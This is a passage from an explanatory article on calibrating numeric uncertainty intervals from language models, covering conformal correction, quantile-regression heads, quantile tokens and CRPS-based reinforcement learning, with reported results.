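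An investigator can also correct the two bounds separately, which helps if a model tends to guess low. Romano and colleagues show that this guarantees the error rate in each tail. In their tests of neural networks, correcting the bounds separately made the intervals about 13% wider on average.

Correcting an interval is harder when the forecast has no comparable questions. The rank argument requires the new question to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that nothing about it makes a large error more or less likely than before. Last year's metal forecasts might meet this condition in a calm market, but not if a new export ban disrupts supply. A one-off question, such as the cost of the first crewed mission to Mars, has no natural calibration set. A new model version, a reworded prompt or a different question order also requires a new set of calibration answers, because each can change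 the errors.

Intervals corrected with a calibration set can still have low coverage or be wide. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used conformal methods to put intervals around the scores that language models gave to other models' writing. Coverage was close to 90% for most methods on summaries, but most methods fell short on reasoning tasks, and the intervals were wide in the few cases that reached 90%.

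A corrected interval is also no longer the model's own report. When 80 to 120 million ounces becomes 45 to 155 million, the extra 35 million at each end comes from a miss on a different question. Qin and Andriushchenko similarly point out that conformal prediction is applied to an existing predictor and doesn't test whether a model can produce calibrated intervals itself. An investigator who cares about faithfulness should therefore keep the original interval alongside the corrected one.

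### Training models to give quantiles

Another approach is to change the model. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) replaced the part of Mistral-7B that predicts the next token with one that outputs 200 quantiles of a price. They trained it with the pinball loss on descriptions of products, used cars and boats. The model produces all 200 quantiles at once from the same internal state, so neither the median nor the tails come first.

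The calibration error is the average gap between each quantile's level and the share of true prices below that quantile. The table compares the trained model with a simpler method that uses the prices of similar items as its distribution.

| Data | Training examples | Calibration error, trained model | Calibration error, similar items | Width of 95% interval relative to price, trained model | Width, similar items |
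|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 500,000 | 0.042 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 6.12 |
| Used cars | 350,000 | 0.054 | 0.022 | 0.20 | 2.64 |
| Boats | 8,000 | 0.076 | 0.025 | 1.28 | 7.87 |

The simpler method was better calibrated, but its intervals were 6 to 13 times as wide. The trained model's errors are small on average, but an average over 200 levels is a poor measure of error in the extreme tails.

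Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, gave each of 99 quantiles its own token at the end of the input and showed the model eight similar examples. They trained Qwen3 models to predict the distributions of an Airbnb listing's prices over time and of waiting times for answers on Stack Overflow. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the 90% intervals were about half as wide as with the earlier design given the same examples, and the quantiles were more accurate.

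Zhu and colleagues' main results don't include coverage, so the narrower intervals could be overconfident. When they trained the same model with the pinball loss instead, its 95% intervals were about 40 times as wide, yet it did better on a measure based on the CRPS, which is another reason for caution. The new design can also give quantiles in the wrong order. Sorting them afterward slightly improved accuracy, while a design that forced them into order doubled the width of the 95% intervals.

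Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, instead trained a model to spread its repeated answers correctly. The model gives 12 answers to each training question, and the software calculates the CRPS of the whole set:

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance of the answers from the truth, minus half the average distance between two answers, counting each answer's zero distance from itself.

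The reward for each answer is how much worse the CRPS would be without it. Suppose the true silver deficit is 100 and the model answers 60, 80 and 160. The CRPS is 17.8. It would be 25 without the 160, 25 without the 80 and 20 without the 60. The 160 gets the same reward as the 80, although it is furthest from the truth, because it is the only answer above the true value. A reward for closeness alone would favor the 80 and teach the model to repeat its best guess.

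Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the speed and memory use of code and the properties of molecules. Coverage of its 90% intervals missed the target by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 15 after ordinary training on the correct numbers and 42 after training that rewarded close estimates. They measured coverage after rescaling the spread in the same way for all three methods, so the small error is not due to the training alone. Training the model to output quantiles directly gave less accurate estimates in the two tasks where they tried it.

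Intervals may still need correction after training. Without correction, the intervals from quantile networks in Romano and colleagues' tests contained the true value 88.5% of the time instead of the intended 90%. They also cite other work in which coverage ranged from the intended 95% to well below 50%, depending on the training settings. Training usually needs many more examples with known answers than correction does. Vedula and colleagues, for example, used between 8,000 and 500,000 examples of the kind of price the model would later predict. None of the experiments tested one-off questions.
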